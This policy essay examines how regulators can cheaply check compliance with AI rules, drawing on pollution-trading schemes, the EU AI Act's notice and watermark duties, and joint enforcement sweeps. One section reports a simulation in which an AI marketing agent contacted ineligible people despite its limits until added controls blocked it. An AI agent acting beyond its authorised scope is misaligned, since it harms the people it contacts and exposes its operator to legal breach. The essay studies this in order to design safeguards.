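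New Source Review, the other rule, came from the Clean Air Act, which let old plants keep polluting under weaker limits until their owners modified them. A modified plant needed a permit and modern pollution controls, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Routine maintenance did not count as modification. Each company decided for itself whether its work was maintenance or modification, without having to tell the government, and only a long investigation could show that it had judged wrongly. The EPA eventually sued 16 of the 25 largest coal-power companies, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued two more. These cases dominated the EPA's litigation for two decades.

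The two percentages measure different things. The first is a compliance rate, while the second is the share of companies that anyone sued over a period of many years, and a lawsuit is not proof of a violation. Obeying the Acid Rain Program was also much cheaper, partly because railway deregulation had cut the price of low-sulphur coal. Still, both rules covered the same companies, so the common explanation of a good or bad "compliance culture" is unlikely to account for the gap.

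California ran a similar trading scheme, RECLAIM, for a wider range of industrial sites, and it went less well. The sites differed so much that the state could not calculate emissions the same way at all of them. Equipment malfunctioned early on, and the scheme had no automatic penalties. Inspectors ended up auditing every site every year. AI deployers differ from one another far more than those sites did, so no single way of measuring compliance will work for all AI rules.

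### Three questions to ask of a duty

Two other rules in Giles's book got good results by different means. The EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program covers about 8,000 facilities, and on average fewer than 2 percent break its rules. An online tool tells a company whether it has to report, EPA staff contact companies that seem to be missing from the program, and a public website flags those that stop reporting without a valid reason. The other rule concerns the weedkiller paraquat. Since 2000, 17 people have died after accidentally drinking paraquat that someone had poured into a drinks container. In 2016 the EPA required packaging that releases the liquid only into spraying equipment, so safety no longer depends on people following a warning label.

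These cases suggest three questions to ask of any duty:

1. Can an outsider see whether it applies? Under New Source Review, only the company knew.
2. Can a machine check it? In the Acid Rain Program, software could compare tons emitted with allowances held.
3. Is the compliant option the default? With the new paraquat container, breaking the rule takes more effort than obeying it.

The first two matter because a sanction requires every step of a case to succeed, so the success rates of the steps multiply. In the earlier example, the authority learned of one violator in ten but could sanction only one in forty. If the rule's scope is obvious and a screenshot proves the breach, it can sanction one in ten. If software also finds nine violators in ten, the authority could sanction nearly all of them, provided it has the staff to send the letters. A good default helps even more, because it reduces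 the number of violators.

The table applies the questions to six duties that AI laws impose or could impose.

| Duty | Can an outsider see whether it applies? | Can a machine check it? | Is compliance the default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they face a chatbot | Usually | Yes | Yes, if the supplier builds in the notice |
| Marking AI-generated content | Yes, for a public image generator | Only if the checker can read the mark | Yes, if the generator adds it |
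| Registering a system | Often not, because it depends on the system's use | Yes, by comparing lists | No, unless customers may use only registered systems |
| Publishing a bias audit | Not where employers judge the scope themselves | It can find the audit but not judge its quality | No |
| Keeping a risk-management system | Often not, for the same reason as registration | It can find the documents but not tell whether anyone follows them | No |
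| Avoiding discriminatory effects | Yes, the duty binds nearly every employer | Rarely, because it takes paired tests or applicants' records | No |

The duty not to discriminate has the clearest scope and protects people most directly, but it is the hardest to check.

Online compliance checkers have the same weakness, because a questionnaire can establish what kind of system a firm has but not how the firm runs it. Of the 12 tools that Tao and colleagues studied, nine covered the AI Act's transparency duties, but only four or five covered each duty in areas such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

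### Notices and marks under the AI Act

The transparency duties are the AI Act's best candidates for cheap checking. They apply whatever a system's risk class, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out, so officials do not first have to settle whether a system is high-risk. Reed Smith lists four situations that they cover:

- people deal directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot;
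- a system generates text, images, audio or video, which the provider must mark so that software can recognise it;
- a system reads people's emotions or sorts them by biometric traits;
- a deployer publishes a deepfake, or certain AI-written text on matters of public interest.

The chatbot duty also takes firms little time to meet. At one company described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), staff needed about two hours to check and document that its chatbot met the requirement. The company already had a notice, so a firm without one would need a little longer. An authority could make its own scans easier by publishing a standard notice with a short tag for the page's code, which a web designer could paste in and a scanner could read.

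AI agents make disclosure harder to check. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the person affected by an ordinary chatbot is its user, whereas an agent's actions can affect people who never used it. Scanning a firm's website won't show whether its agent's emails to strangers disclosed that a machine wrote them.

Marking content is harder still. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators before the marking duty applied. They asked each for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually Donald Trump in a McDonald's, then searched the files and the providers' documentation for signs of marking. They found machine-readable marks for 19 of the 50. Nine put a visible label on their images, but five of those let users remove it, for example by paying for a subscription.

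Small providers marked their images much less often than large ones. Of the ten companies that ran their own models, eight marked their images. Of the 15 apps and websites that sold other developers' models under their own brand, three did, and one of those marked only some images. Many apps used models from two developers, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Both offer watermarking code with some of their models, but the apps' images often lacked the watermark.

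The Act puts the marking duty on whoever provides the finished app. Requiring the few large model developers to build in a mark that stays on by default might achieve more than pursuing the apps, especially since only 3 of the 40 providers that researchers found through search engines and app stores were in the EU. Someone who runs an open-weight model could still remove the mark.

A scanner also has to be able to detect the marks that providers use. Meta had said it put invisible watermarks in its images but had not shared the tool for detecting them. The European Commission has endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice as an adequate way to comply, according to Net Influencer. If most providers follow it and settle on the same methods, one scanner could check them all. Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) found in *Transparency as Architecture* that no shared format existed for material that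 people and AI produce together.

Even a missing mark proves little about a picture found online. The Act requires no marks on images made before 2 August 2026, and social networks often strip hidden data from uploaded files. An authority therefore has to generate its own test images, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did.

### Writing an AI agent's limits into its settings

An authority can also check a duty with little effort if the firm has to write down what its AI system may do. In Voroshilov's simulation of an asset manager, the AI agent wrote to ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs when its settings were vague, and in 4 when one sentence in the settings stated who was eligible. That sentence limited the agent to existing clients whom the firm had classed as professional investors and who had agreed to marketing.

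Voroshilov then gave the vaguely instructed agent four controls:

- a statement of its purpose, which it saw at every step;
- a search tool that refused to return contacts outside that purpose;
- a log of what the firm had authorised and what the agent did;
- a check of every email against the purpose before it went out.

With all four controls, the agent contacted nobody unlawfully in 15 runs, and in 13 of them it reached all 14 eligible clients. Voroshilov then removed some controls to see which mattered. Without the search restriction, the agent looked up ineligible people in 11 of 15 runs but never wrote to them. With only the log and the final check, it tried to write to ineligible people between 2 and 12 times a run, and the check stopped every attempt. But these runs took about twice as many steps, and in two of them the agent reached no clients.

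A regulator could turn this into a duty that an official can check by reading a few files. The firm would have to state whom the agent may contact and why, check each message against that statement, and keep the log. Reading the agent's emails would be a poor substitute, because each email was correct but went to the wrong people. Hong Kong's securities regulator requires a person to review AI output in high-risk uses, but a reviewer would probably have missed this breach.

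Testing the model in advance would not have been enough either, because the agent's mistakes depended on the firm's records. With one set of records it ignored the investor classification and respected consent, while with another it ignored consent in all 15 runs.

The evidence is thin. Voroshilov simulated one firm and one task, was the only judge of the breaches, tested the controls on only one model, and has a commercial interest in AI governance advice. But the controls cost so little that a regulator could recommend them now and wait for better evidence before making them compulsory.

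### Compliance checks built into software

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose automating both compliance checks and repairs. A program called the Inspector would check an AI system against the law and identify any defect, such as a dataset with too many errors, along with the provision it breaks. A second program, the Mechanic, would try to fix the defect, for instance by correcting the data or retraining the model, and the Inspector would check again. This would suit systems that change every week, which is too often for a yearly audit to keep up with. Marino and Lane have not built either program.

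*Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (2026) describes a way to write each legal duty as a formal rule that people can read. People still have to interpret the law, but software turns each rule into tests and runs them on the records that an AI system produces.

Such checks can give wrong results when the information they receive is incomplete or false. Marino and Lane warn that an Inspector that lacks a relevant fact may pass a system that breaks the law, and that some facts would come from unverified suppliers. The furniture shop's software could record that a manager clicked "approve" next to each ranking, but not whether she had read the CVs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that software meets a specification), reaches a similar conclusion. These methods can prove that a system fulfils a precisely stated technical duty, but they cannot supply the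 evidence about procedures and human oversight that regulators also need.

The Acid Rain Program made missing records expensive, and an AI rule could do the same. If the furniture shop had no log showing who reviewed a ranking, the authority would presume that nobody did, unless the shop could show otherwise. Leaving logging on would then be the shop's easiest option. The presumption would be fair only if the supplier, which controls the software, had to turn logging on by default.

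### What easily checked rules miss

Some rules are easy to check because they require very little. Telling patients that they are talking to a chatbot does not protect them from dangerous advice. A New York employer can publish an audit with terrible results and still comply with the hiring-tool law. Reed and colleagues complain that the AI Act's detailed requirements for governance and oversight tend to turn compliance into box-ticking.

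Broad standards can also reach harms that nobody foresaw. Reed and colleagues point to the EU's data protection law, which sets outcomes that firms must achieve. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority used it to ban ChatGPT temporarily, although the law does not mention chatbots. Authorities in France, Britain, Italy and Greece acted against the face search company Clearview AI under the same kind of law. The Dutch authority rejected the Dutch tax office's argument that no human had decided to discriminate against benefit applicants. The AI Act's list of banned practices, by contrast, did not cover "nudify" apps until legislators amended it.

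But these were large and conspicuous targets, and a small authority can carry out few such investigations. These cases are weak evidence of how a broad standard would work for thousands of shops and clinics. Reed and colleagues also concede that regulators soften such standards in practice, because they rarely impose severe penalties on a firm that followed official guidance.

Fixed thresholds can lead to gaming. Under an earlier US rule on bacteria in drinking water, a larger water system was in violation if more than 5 percent of its samples in a month tested positive. A system with 3 positive samples out of 40 was at 7.5 percent, but if it took 20 more samples and all were clean, it finished at exactly 5 percent and avoided a violation. Giles cites a study estimating that this practice hid almost a third of violations in one state. Similarly, if a law required hiring tools to reach a set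 selection ratio, employers would be tempted to repeat the audit on different months' data until the tool passed. Regulators can limit this by choosing the sample themselves.

A crude check can increase the danger. Before the South Korean ferry Sewol sank in 2014, killing more than 300 people, inspectors checked for overloading by looking at how low the ship sat in the water. The crew could hide extra cargo by carrying less ballast, the weight that keeps a ship stable. If an AI authority measured human oversight by how often staff overrule the software, a shop could pass the check by overruling a few rankings at random.

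American sewage rules show how to combine the two approaches. Before 1972, states were supposed to set each plant's discharge limits based on the condition of its river, which led to many disputes. Congress then required every plant to meet the same minimum treatment standard, to meet stricter limits where a river needed them, and to report its own discharges. A little over 20 years later, 99 percent of the 16,024 plants met the minimum, helped by about $61 billion in federal money.

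An AI law could require notices and logs from everyone and reserve the general ban on discrimination for serious cases. Suppliers could build the notices and logs into their products at relatively low cost, and an investigator who suspected discrimination would already have records to examine.

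## Sharing staff, evidence and powers between regulators

An investigator who suspects that the furniture shop's CV software ranks older applicants lower would want to know how it treats applicants to other employers. Those employers may be in several countries, and a labour inspector, an equality body or a foreign AI authority may already hold some of their records. Regulators can sometimes work together on cases like this when they are too small to handle them alone.

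### What regulators can pool

Regulators can save money by sharing specialists. Suppose each of the EU's 27 countries needs about 300 hours a year from someone who can test voice-cloning software. A country that hires its own specialist pays for roughly 1,600 hours and uses about a fifth of them. A shared team could cover all 8,100 hours with about five people instead of 27, but countries would have to wait their turn, and someone would have to decide which cases come first.

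| What regulators share | What it saves | Cost in speed | Cost in accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical experts | Hiring the same rare skills many times | Cases queue for a few people | Outside experts may also work for AI companies |
| Testing tools, such as a scanner for chatbot notices | Building the same tool many times | Little, once the tool exists | One fault in the tool sends wrong letters everywhere |
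| Case files | Proving the same breach twice | Translation and confidentiality checks | A firm may not know who holds its documents |
| Legal powers | Separate proceedings in each country | Other authorities wait for whoever holds the power | If the holder does nothing, nobody else can act |

Regulators that share evidence still have only their own powers. In 2024 the British and Canadian privacy regulators began a joint investigation of 23andMe, a genetic testing company that had suffered a data breach. A year later the British regulator fined the company £2.31 million, but the Canadian regulator had no power to issue fines.

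Under a 1982 agreement, European countries and Canada inspect foreign ships in their ports and enter the results in a common database, so an operator can't escape a ship's bad record by sending it to another member country. High-risk ships are inspected every five or six months and low-risk ones every two or three years. Tracking AI products this way would be harder because ships carry a permanent identification number, whereas a seller can quickly rename an AI product.

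### The AI Office and the national authorities

Each EU country must have at least one market surveillance authority, which can demand documents, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The AI Office in Brussels has always been the sole supervisor of general-purpose models. The AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also made it the sole supervisor of two kinds of AI system:

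- systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company, or corporate group, that made the model;
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

The first kind has exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, as well as certain systems of police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer belongs to the same group as the provider. The table applies these rules to some typical cases.

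| Case | Who supervises the provider? | Who supervises the deployer? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop rents CV software that a small firm built on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| The clinic uses a chatbot made by the model's own developer | AI Office | National authority |
| A very large social network builds a chatbot into its service | AI Office | AI Office, for the network itself |
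| A person sells an image app that runs on someone else's open-weight model | National authority | National authority |

The amendment therefore relieves national authorities of some very large providers but of hardly any small actors. It also splits some cases between the national authority and the AI Office. If 50 clinics use a model developer's own chatbot and it shows no notice, the national authority can write to the clinics, but it has to ask the AI Office to get the product corrected. The request must name the provider, describe the facts and give reasons for suspecting a breach. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, which is longer than the three months the Bundesnetzagentur would need for a round of 530 clinics by the earlier rough estimate. The AI Office has no fixed deadline for finishing.

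The AI Office can ask a national authority to carry out an inspection for it, and can borrow national investigators if the investigators' employer agrees. Both arrangements shift national staff to the AI Office's work, so an authority with a few dozen posts has to weigh each request against its own cases. The AI Office can charge a company that broke the rules for the full cost of the investigation, but any fine goes into the EU budget.

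Before the AI Office rules against a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file. Further regulations set the details. The regulation for general-purpose models has been in force since 10 August 2026 and covers how providers open a model to testing and how the Commission selects independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation for AI systems was still a draft in November.

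The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supported the draft's rules on file access and on limitation periods (how long after a breach the AI Office can still act). It asked for equal treatment in procedural time limits and for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information. Without that protection, a small company might not report the supplier whose model runs its product, because it could lose its account with that supplier.

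### Countries without a complete authority

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities under the AI Act. According to a country table kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, nine had done so fully by 17 June 2026, twelve had done so partly, and Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named none. Marcelin (2026) noted in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, that the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries for 27 countries in March. EU legislators gave the late start of national authorities as one reason for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

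A country can designate an authority and still leave most of the Act unsupervised. The Future of Life Institute's table lists Denmark among the nine. But Denmark's law, Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), gives three bodies the power to supervise only banned practices. A bill to cover the rest lapsed when Denmark held an election in March 2026.

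When the duties on chatbots and deepfakes took effect in August, the Danish ministry said it was still working on naming the supervisors, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The chair of the country's Data Ethics Council objected that a person who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The industry association pointed out that companies can't postpone their own compliance until parliament returns.

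In September, Denmark's Agency for Digital Government announced that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, including some in telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). However, the Danish law lists the banned practices by letter and predates the ban on "undressing" apps, so it is doubtful whether the agency can act against the person with the image app.

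*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) used a database of 30 European countries and found that about two-thirds spread supervision over existing sector regulators, while about a quarter gave it mainly to one body. The classification is debatable because it puts the Netherlands in the second group, although a Dutch draft law names ten authorities.

Ireland is the clearest case of enforcement divided among regulators. Its market surveillance authorities are 15 existing bodies, including the central bank, the data protection commission and the health and safety authority. The government planned to set up a national AI office by August 2026 to coordinate them. If 15 bodies shared the 43 posts planned at Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, each would get fewer than three people on average, and one resignation could leave a regulator with nobody who understood AI.

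### Shared experts, investigations and decisions

The Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, which mainly supports the AI Office but can also advise national authorities. A country may have to pay for the advice, and since the 2026 amendment it pays the same rate as the Commission. Paying per case is much cheaper than employing a specialist who is busy two months a year. The panel will be less useful for ordinary cases, such as confirming that a chatbot lacks a required notice, because these don't need scientific expertise. The Act also lets the Commission designate testing facilities that authorities can share.

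Under the EU AI Act, national authorities and the Commission can propose joint investigations, which the AI Office helps coordinate, but only into categories of high-risk AI that present a serious risk in at least two countries. An older EU law on product checks lets authorities agree on joint activities more generally, so several of them could still scan one profession's chatbots in the same month.

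For a small authority, the most powerful form of sharing may be a procedure that requires no joint work. If an authority finds that an AI system is dangerous or unlawful and the provider does not correct it, the authority can restrict the system in its own country and notify the others. If neither another authority nor the Commission objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and all EU countries must take similar action. For banned practices, the period is 30 days. One well-proved case against an "undressing" app could therefore close the whole EU market to it. But each country still has to carry out the restriction, and the app's owner can release it again under a new name.

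Regulators can share evidence less freely than decisions. The AI Office may use what it collects about an AI system only to enforce the AI Act. Officials who enforce the Digital Services Act may use that information only if the company agrees, and a company under investigation has little reason to agree. The rule stops officials from collecting documents under one law to use under another, but they may have to ask for the same documents twice.

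Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documents created or kept under the AI Act from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, an equality body with a complaint from a rejected applicant could get the furniture shop's logs this way. It would then use its expertise to judge the discrimination claim, and the AI authority would deal with the software.

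### What joint sweeps and cases have achieved

Joint sweeps let regulators check many services with few resources. In one week of early 2024, 26 privacy authorities from around the world checked 1,010 websites and apps for deceptive design, meaning layouts and wording that steer people towards giving up more data. Staff acted as ordinary users trying to find the privacy settings, refuse tracking or delete an account. They found at least one deceptive pattern on 97 percent of the websites and apps. At about the same time, consumer authorities checked 642 subscription services and found at least one on 76 percent.

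The 97 percent figure is high partly because the authorities counted long or difficult privacy policies, which 89 percent of the sites had. More worryingly, 57 percent made the least private option the easiest to choose. The sweep was not a legal investigation, and each authority decided for itself what to do next. No published recheck shows how many of the sites improved.

EU consumer authorities have done better at following up. Since 2007 they have run sweeps, in which they check one type of website at the same time, using the same questions. Each authority then writes to the traders in its country that failed, and can fine them if necessary. For several sweeps, the Commission published the compliance rate before and after this follow-up.

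| Sweep | Websites checked | Complied at first | Complied after follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics, 2009 | 369 | 44 percent | 84 percent |
| Event tickets, 2010 | 414 | 40 percent | 88 percent |
| Consumer credit, 2011 | 562 | 30 percent | 75 percent |
| Travel bookings, 2013 | 552 | 31 percent | 62 percent |

The figures measure changes in behaviour, since the second covers the same websites as the first. They are the closest thing to evidence that joint action raises compliance, but they do not prove it. There was no comparison group, and the figures do not cover shops outside the sweep or show whether the improvement lasted. They also cannot separate the effect of working together from the effect of sending letters. The British cookie review did at least as well with one regulator working alone. Working together probably helped most by giving small authorities a ready-made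 checklist and a deadline.

American state attorneys general bring some cases jointly. A few states lead the investigation, others contribute money or staff, and the company negotiates one settlement with all of them. In 2022 Google agreed to pay $391.5 million to 40 states over its tracking of users' locations, after a four-year investigation led by Oregon and Nebraska. The average share was just under $10 million. Arizona and California, which pursued Google separately on the same issue, obtained $85 million and $93 million. A state that can afford its own case may therefore recover more alone, but most of the 40 would have struggled to run one.

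The attorneys general also have a joint task force on robocalls. In August 2025 it sent warnings to 37 phone companies, and by the end of the year it reported that 13 of them had been removed from the federal robocall database and that 19 no longer turned up when investigators traced suspicious calls. Few joint actions report compliance data like this. But the FCC had removed more than a thousand companies from the same database that August, so the warnings can't account for all of the change.

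### One technical body or many sector regulators

Organisations that answer to regulators tend to prefer having just one. When Denmark consulted on its AI bill, the association of Danish municipalities warned that several AI supervisors could cause confusion (KL's *Høringssvar om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser*). ATP, a large Danish pension institution, asked for one or only a few authorities to supervise high-risk systems. The German association of testing companies welcomed the decision to concentrate supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur (TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*), although its members may earn money from AI testing.

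A central body also sees more of each product. If 15 regulators each receive one complaint about the same CV software, none of them sees the pattern that a single office would. A central body's decisions are also likely to be more consistent. Two teams within one Dutch food authority fined at very different rates, and 15 agencies with different traditions would probably differ more.

Sector regulators already visit firms for other reasons. A labour inspector checking a furniture shop's machinery could spend an extra hour asking the manager to show how she reviewed the last ten AI rankings. Across 5,000 visits, that would take 5,000 hours, whereas full cases against the same firms would take 500,000. The short check would miss subtle bias, but it would find managers who have never reviewed a ranking and those who did not know they had to.

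Visits by labour inspectors are a good way to spread knowledge of the rules, but they would do little to deter managers who break the rule to save money. If inspectors visit 5 percent of shops a year, the expected fine is at most €1,500, while breaking the rule saves €20,000. When time is short, inspectors will also reasonably prioritise an unguarded saw over a CV program.

No one has compared the two models for AI, but they can be combined. France's draft law would leave supervision with existing authorities, coordinated by the consumer protection directorate. PEReN, a government team of about twenty data scientists and engineers, builds tools for several regulators and is meant to support the AI supervisors. For small deployers, it seems better for the central team to test products and write a one-page list of questions, which inspectors then ask on visits they would make anyway.

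The combination does not cover people whom no sector regulator visits. Nobody inspects the home of a person who sells an image app, and 15 authorities could each assume that the case belongs to another. A country that divides the work therefore has to name one authority for all remaining cases, as Germany's law does with the Bundesnetzagentur.
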